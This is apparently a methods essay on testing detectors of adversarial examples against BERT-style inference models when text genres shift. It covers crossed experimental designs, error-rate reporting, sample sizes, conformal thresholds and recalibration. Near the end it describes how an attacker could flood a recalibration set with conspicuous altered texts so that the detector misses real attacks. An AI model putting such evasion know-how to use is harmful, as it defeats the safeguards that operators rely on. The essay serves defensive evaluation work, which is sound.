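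A detector's good results on new datasets are weak evidence that it will handle new attacks, and vice versa. GPS handled a new review collection well but not every new attack, while the sharpness detector showed the opposite pattern. Neither Mosca and colleagues nor Tuck and Verma tested a further kind of change, far-boundary attacks, which continue until the victim model gives its wrong answer with high confidence.

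### Why malicious prompts are a different target

A prompt is malicious because of what it asks for, so a request for a phishing email is malicious whichever model receives it, even if nobody has disguised it. An NLI adversarial example, however, may have entirely innocent content. It is adversarial because someone altered it and a particular victim model now answers wrongly. For example, most of the word-level MultiNLI attacks by Liu and colleagues fooled one BERT model but not another that differed only in its random seed.

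A good reader can recognise most malicious prompts from the text alone, as the language models did when Wang and colleagues asked them directly. The same reader could label an altered inference pair correctly, but would also need the victim model's answer to tell whether the attack had worked. Jailbreaks fall between these cases because they combine a harmful request with wording designed to get past a model's safeguards.

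Malicious and benign prompts often come from different sources, so a probe can score well by recognising the source. In the NLI experiments, by contrast, each attacked pair is an altered version of a benign pair from the same corpus, so genre is almost no help in telling attacked pairs from benign ones. The gaps of 8 to 16.5 points that Fomin measured therefore cannot be used to estimate how much an NLI detector would lose on a new genre.

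In new settings, a model's vectors can probably still reveal a great deal about where a text came from. That also matters for distance-based detectors, even though they are never trained to recognise the source.

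## How to test and report a detector on mismatched data

A text's vector may show that it comes from a new genre, but not how many extra errors the genre causes. To measure those errors, a tester has to change the genre and keep everything else the same. The published MultiNLI experiments included no matched pairs, so they could not measure them.

### A crossed design

The tester trains one victim model on the five matched genres and uses it in every run, with one attack at fixed settings and the same number of successful attacks from each genre. The detector's reference, fitting, calibration and test sets can then each come from matched or mismatched genres, which gives 16 combinations. These six are the most informative:

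| Run | Reference set | Fitting set | Calibration set | Test set | FPR | TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Matched | Matched | Matched | Matched | | | |
| New genres | Matched | Matched | Matched | Mismatched | | | |
| New threshold | Matched | Matched | Mismatched | Mismatched | | | |
| New weights | Matched | Mismatched | Mismatched | Mismatched | | | |
| New reference set | Mismatched | Mismatched | Mismatched | Mismatched | | | |
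| Reversal | Mismatched | Mismatched | Mismatched | Matched | | | |

For MDRE, Liu and colleagues in effect did only the "New weights" run. The public code from Liu, Dras and Zhang takes the dataset, attack and detector as options, so adding the other runs should not require starting from scratch.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The baseline is already far below the accuracy on film reviews | Inference itself is hard for the detector |
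| FPR rises with new genres, AUROC holds, and a new threshold restores both rates | Only the threshold was misplaced |
| AUROC falls with new genres and recovers with new weights | The detector had learned a rule that suits only the matched genres |
| AUROC recovers only with a new reference set | Benign pairs lay too far from the matched reference examples |
| AUROC stays low even with a new reference set | The mismatched genres are harder, or the victim represents them poorly |
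| AUROC is also below the baseline in the reversal | The detector suffers from any change of genre, not just from hard ones |

Changing the threshold doesn't change the scores, so it cannot change AUROC, and any difference in AUROC points to a programming error. The other ten combinations can show the effect of a new reference set without new weights, which the six runs cannot. They take little extra computation because the program can reuse the same attacks and vectors.

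Several other differences between the matched and mismatched sets could be mistaken for an effect of genre. Average premise length is about the same in both sets, but it varies widely between individual genres. The tester should therefore sample pairs so that both sets have the same distribution of lengths, mix of labels, and number of edits per attack.

The two reference sets must be the same size, because the distance to the nearest of n examples shrinks roughly as n^(−1/m) in a space with m local dimensions. If m is 10, nearest distances are about 1.5 times as large with a reference set of 5,000 pairs as with one of 314,162, the number Liu and colleagues used to train BERT. Both sets should also exclude the victim's training pairs, since the victim may represent them differently.

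MultiNLI has enough such pairs. MDRE could draw 1,000 reference and 1,000 calibration examples from the roughly 2,000 test pairs in each genre, without needing their correct labels. The roughly 2,000 development pairs per genre could supply about 500 examples for fitting and 1,500 for testing.

Some genres may be harder than others. The tester can account for this better, with more computation, by training five victims, each on four of the five matched genres, and treating the left-out genre as new. Every genre is then familiar to four victims and new to one, so its own difficulty largely cancels out. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, tested a detector of machine-written text in a similar way. They left out one of ten domains at a time and kept the same text generators, so that only the topic domain changed.

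A final check uses a classifier that is given only word counts. In *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used one to validate a test of membership inference, the task of deciding whether a text was in a model's training data. They matched training texts and other texts on length and vocabulary, and on date and quality where possible, until the classifier's average AUROC was 0.50, which is chance level. When they deliberately mismatched the two groups, the AUROC of actual membership-inference methods changed by up to 0.42.

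Someone testing an NLI detector cannot match vocabulary across genres, because vocabulary is part of what makes a genre. But they can use the same kind of classifier to try to separate attacked from benign pairs within each genre. If the classifier succeeds more often in the matched genres, the attacks are easier to spot there, and a detector could do better on those genres for that reason alone.

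### Error rates at a threshold fixed in advance

A report should give a detector's FPR and TPR on mismatched data, first at the threshold set on matched data and then at a threshold reset on the mismatched data. The first pair of rates shows how the detector performs on a new genre before recalibration, and the second shows how much recalibration can recover. The report should also include AUROC as a measure of ranking, but AUROC can be high even when a detector is unusable.

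Shen and colleagues tested a fine-tuned RoBERTa detector whose AUROC on unseen domains averaged 0.934. Yet if texts were flagged when their predicted probability of being machine-written was at least 0.95, the detector would have wrongly flagged 3,019 of 5,000 human-written texts (60.4%). The AUROC remained high because machine-written texts tended to score even closer to 1.

When Shen and colleagues instead measured the TPR at an FPR of 1% in each new domain, it averaged 58.8%, compared with 80.1% in an ordinary test on familiar domains. A new threshold would therefore stop most of the false alarms, but the detector would still miss more machine-written text than it did on familiar domains, because it also ranked texts less accurately.

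Their tests across benchmarks show that a detector with a higher AUROC can perform worse at a low FPR. On a collection of academic text, a detector trained on another benchmark had an AUROC of 0.920 but caught only 4.2% of machine-written text at an FPR of 1%. A detector trained on peer reviews had a lower AUROC, 0.785, but caught 34.0% at the same FPR.

Testers must also report which data they used to set the threshold. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) found that a detector set to give a 1% false-positive rate wrongly flagged 40% of formal essays by native English speakers. When the threshold was set to catch 90% of machine-written text from a familiar domain, the detector flagged 5.5% of those essays. To catch 90% of text from unseen generators, it had to flag 69% of formal human writing from other collections. The false-positive rate at a 90% true-positive rate ("FPR at 90% TPR")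 can therefore describe very different levels of harm, depending on which attacks the tester used to measure the TPR.

Smirnov also found that recalibration removed the excess false alarms on professional journalism, which were partly due to length, but left some of the excess on student essays.

Benchmarks for adversarial text usually fix either the FPR or the TPR and report the other. Yoo and colleagues fix the FPR at 10% and report the TPR. STAKEOUT, which Colombo and colleagues built from nine attacks and three datasets, fixes the TPR at 90% and reports the FPR. In STAKEOUT, a Mahalanobis detector for BERT had an AUROC of 0.888 and an FPR of 49.7% when it used the last layer's vectors. When it used the model's raw class scores instead, the AUROC was only 0.013 higher, at 0.901, but the FPR was 17.4 points lower, at 32.3%.

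Fixing one rate, such as the true-positive rate (TPR), makes detectors easy to compare. But if the tester chooses the threshold from the test scores, the test cannot show whether a threshold carried over from another source would have been wrong. An operator also needs labelled attacks to set a threshold by its TPR.

A report should give the FPR for each genre separately, because an average can hide a genre in which the detector works badly. For example, if the rates in five genres are 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.6%, 0.8% and 3%, the average is 1%, but the rate for people who write in the last genre is three times that.

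Reports should give a detector's precision at realistic attack rates. Yoo and colleagues tested RDE on film reviews with about equal numbers of attacked and clean texts, and again with about one attacked text for every nine clean ones. The AUROC hardly changed (0.987 and 0.986), and the TPR was 98.8% both times. But the F1 score fell from 95.0 to 73.7, which implies that precision fell from about 91% to 59%. If only 1% of inputs were attacks, precision would be about 9%.

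### Which inputs belong in the test

Yoo and colleagues describe two ways to build a test set. In the first, the tester draws two separate groups of texts, attacks one and uses the other as the benign group, which makes it easy to choose the ratio of attacks to benign texts. In the second, the tester attacks a group of texts and also uses the originals as the benign group, so the ratio depends on how often the attack succeeds. RDE and the detectors compared with it gave similar results under both methods, except that the ratio affected F1.

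Both methods keep benign texts that the victim misclassifies, as a realistic test should. Suppose a detector flags 5% of the benign pairs that the victim gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong. With BERT's accuracy of 82% on mismatched pairs, the true FPR is 0.82 × 5% + 0.18 × 30%, or 9.5%. A test that leaves out the victim's mistakes would give an FPR of 5%. It would also miss part of the effect of a new genre, where the victim may make more mistakes.

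If the test includes both originals and altered copies, each original and its copy must be on the same side of the fitting/test split. Otherwise a flexible detector could memorise an original as benign and recognise the altered version by comparison. For the same reason, Shen and colleagues kept all peer reviews of one paper together when splitting their data into training and validation sets. In MultiNLI, pairs that share a premise should stay together. The originals of test attacks should stay out of the reference set, or an attacked pair's nearest neighbour may be its own original.

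The test also needs the noisy benign group described earlier, with its FPR reported separately, because if noisy pairs make up a tenth of the benign inputs, an FPR of 50% on them adds only 5 percentage points to the overall FPR. The tester should make noisy copies in both matched and mismatched genres, because a typo and an unfamiliar genre may together push a score over the threshold when neither would alone.

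Annotators should check whether attacks changed the correct labels of the pairs. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) compared how natural adversarial texts seemed to readers, using only texts whose sentiment label from annotators matched the original. An NLI test could apply the same filter and report the TPR both for all attacks and for those whose labels annotators confirmed were unchanged. Annotators can check a random sample instead of every attack. If 30% of labels have changed, a sample of 300 attacks estimates that share to within about 5 points. Each set of genres needs its own sample, because a difference in how often labels change could be mistaken for an effect of genre.

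Failed attacks are harder to classify. A real attacker without access to the victim model will often submit altered texts that do not fool it. Attack success also depends heavily on how closely the altered text must resemble the original. In the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues, TextFooler succeeded on 99% of film reviews, but a version with stricter similarity requirements succeeded on only 11%. When they counted failed attempts as adversarial, RDE's AUROC dropped sharply for the subtler attacks. They note that some failed attempts are almost identical to clean text, so a low detection rate does not necessarily mean that an attack is clever. Failed attacks therefore belong in a separate group that is excluded from both the TPR and the FPR.

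The same benign group can be used for every dataset. In their study of malicious prompts, David and Fomin ranked each dataset's attacks against one shared pool of benign prompts. Only four of their 13 datasets contained both kinds of prompt, so computing AUROC within each dataset would have left out most of the attacks, and it could also have been misleading. For one model, an instruction merely to read carefully improved AUROC by an average of 2.4 points within those four datasets, but by 0.8 points over nine datasets when the shared pool was used.

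A shared pool keeps the benign text fixed, which makes it good for comparing attacks but poor for finding false alarms in a new genre. In the earlier example, a new genre raises every score by 1 and the AUROC within each genre is 0.92. Ranking attacks from the new genre against benign text from the old one gives an AUROC of 0.98, so the detector appears to have improved. Ranking benign text from the new genre against attacks from the old one gives 0.76.

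MultiNLI has benign and attacked pairs in every genre, so a tester can report all three figures. The AUROC within each genre measures how well the detector ranks pairs in that genre, and the two crossed figures show which group's scores have shifted.

### How many examples the test needs

If a detector is correct on a share p of n independent test items, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

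The word-level MultiNLI test by Liu and colleagues had about 1,296 items, so MDRE's accuracy of 63% has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.63 × 0.37/1,296), or about 2.6 points. The difference in accuracy between two independent tests of this size has a margin of about 3.7 points. A genre effect of 4 points, one of the rough estimates given earlier for MDRE, would barely exceed this margin.

Low false positive rates need more examples. To estimate an FPR of 1% to within half a point, the tester needs

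n = 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005² ≈ 1,520

benign items. Each mismatched genre's development pairs roughly supply that number, with a few hundred left over for fitting. Pooling all five genres would give a more precise average but would not reduce the number needed for each genre's own rate.

The formula assumes independent items, but crowd workers wrote three hypotheses for each premise. If the sample has three pairs per premise and the correlation between their false alarms is 0.3, the required sample size rises by a factor of 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6, to about 2,430. Using only one pair per premise avoids the problem.

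Results from a single draw of benign examples can also be misleading. Colombo and colleagues repeated each STAKEOUT test with ten random seeds, each selecting different benign texts. For two attacks on film reviews, the FPR at 90% TPR varied by more than 30 points between seeds. A report should therefore give the spread over repeated draws, using the same draws for every detector.

### What a calibrated threshold guarantees

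Conformal anomaly detection is a method for choosing a threshold with a guaranteed FPR. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the standard version. The detector scores n benign calibration examples that played no part in building it. It then compares a new input's score s with the calibration scores s_i:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores with s_i ≥ s) / (n + 1)

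The detector flags the input if p is at most α, the chosen false-positive rate. With 999 calibration examples and α = 1%, it flags an input if no more than nine calibration scores are at least as high as the input's own.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new benign input is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so the chance that it is among the ten highest is 10/1,000, or 1%. Ties can only lower that chance. The guarantee holds even for a poor detector, although a poor detector will catch few attacks.

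The argument does not apply to a fundraising letter when the calibration examples are travel guides and government reports. If letters tend to score higher, they will land in the top ten more than 1% of the time, and the formula does not limit how much more. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that flagging an input means rejecting the hypothesis that it is exchangeable with the calibration data. That hypothesis is false for a letter, so the test is right to reject it, but the operator still gets a false alarm because the letter is harmless.

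Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. An operator has just one, and its threshold may be too low or too high by chance. If the scores have no ties, the actual FPR at a 1% target will lie between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets with 999 examples. With only 99 examples, the range is about 0.03% to 3.7%. With fewer than 99, the smallest possible p-value exceeds 1%, so the detector cannot flag anything at this target.

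Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a correction that makes the guarantee hold for the particular calibration set with a chosen confidence, such as 90%, but the corrected detector catches fewer anomalies. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) gives an upper confidence bound on the false-positive rate at every threshold, which a report could include beside the estimate.

Operators may care more about the share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most (k/m)α, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Here α is now the acceptable share of alarms that are false. With α = 10%, flagging 100 of 10,000 inputs requires the hundredth smallest p-value to be at most 0.001. A p-value that small requires at least 999 calibration examples. The procedure also relies on exchangeability.

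An operator who has unlabelled text from the new genre can sometimes restore the guarantee by weighting the calibration examples. Each example gets a weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where q and p are the densities of benign text in the new and old sources, so examples that resemble the new text count for more. For instance, MultiNLI's government genre contains some letters, which might stand in for fundraising letters.

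The method needs enough overlap between the sources. Suppose 50 of 1,000 calibration pairs have a weight of 18.1 each and the other 950 have 0.1. The effective number of examples, (Σw)²/Σw², is only about 61, too few for a reliable 1% threshold. No weights can represent kinds of text that occur in the new genre but never in the calibration set. The weights are also estimated, and Hennhöfer and colleagues note that the exact guarantee then no longer holds automatically.

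An operator can also monitor the inputs for a failure of exchangeability. One method keeps a running product of ε·p^(ε−1) over successive inputs, with ε between 0 and 1. If ε = 0.5, an input with p = 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, and one with p = 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. Starting from 1, three consecutive inputs with p = 0.01 raise the product to 125.

Under exchangeability, the total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, provided each p-value is valid given the earlier ones. A single fixed calibration set does not ensure this, so the bound may be only approximate in practice. A new genre and a wave of attacks both produce small p-values, so someone has to read a sample of the texts to find out which caused an alarm before deciding whether to recalibrate.

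### Recalibrating on data that may contain attacks

The simplest way to correct a misplaced threshold is to set a new one on recent text from the new genre. If some of that text is already adversarial, high-scoring attacks in it push the threshold up, so the detector raises fewer false alarms than intended and misses more attacks.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured this effect on images. The benign images came from one collection and the outliers from six others, so the outliers were unfamiliar images rather than attacks. The table shows averages for a target FPR of 1% when 5% of the calibration set was outliers.

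| Treatment of the calibration set | Actual FPR | Outliers caught, relative to no treatment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Remove every outlier (needs perfect knowledge) | 0.9% | 1.96 |
| Remove the highest-scoring 5% automatically | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Label the 50 highest scores, remove the outliers | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| Label 50 random examples, keep only the benign ones | 0% | 0 |

Contamination halved the number of outliers caught. Automatic removal discarded benign examples with high scores, which made the FPR more than three times the target. Labelling 50 random examples left too few examples to flag anything at a 1% target FPR. Labelling the 50 highest-scoring examples worked best, recovering about 80% of the lost detections while keeping the FPR below 1%.

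Contamination matters most when the share of attacks in the calibration set exceeds the target FPR. An attacker could exploit this by sending conspicuous altered texts before the operator recalibrates. At a target of 1%, if those texts make up more than 1% of the new calibration set and outscore all benign text, the threshold will fall among their scores, and the detector will flag almost nothing except such texts.

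Bashari and colleagues warn that low-scoring outliers can instead raise the FPR above its target. Their formula implies that this increase is small when contamination is light. If 5% of the calibration set consists of attacks that all score below the threshold, the FPR rises from 1% to at most 1%/0.95, or about 1.05%. The main risk of recalibrating on contaminated data is therefore missed attacks rather than false alarms.

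The operator has to weigh that against the errors caused by keeping the old threshold. In the earlier example where all scores rose by 1, the FPR went from 10% to 39%. With an error that large, recalibration is worthwhile even if the new data contain a few attacks. If the new genre has barely changed the FPR and attacks are likely, it may be better to keep the old threshold until trusted text is available, such as letters archived before the system went into service.

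Labelling the highest-scoring pairs is a reasonable compromise, but it is harder for NLI than for images. An annotator can see whether a pair contains odd wording and whether the victim model answered wrongly, but cannot always tell an attack from an accident. Removing pairs with honest writers' typos from the calibration set would lower the threshold and cause more false alarms for those writers. If the annotator cannot tell from the text alone, they should keep the pair unless other evidence suggests an attack, such as a series of nearly identical queries from one account.

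A tester can measure the risk in advance by repeating the "New threshold" run with attacks making up 0%, 1% and 5% of the calibration set. An operator could then tell from the FPR and TPR how much contamination would make recalibration do more harm than good.
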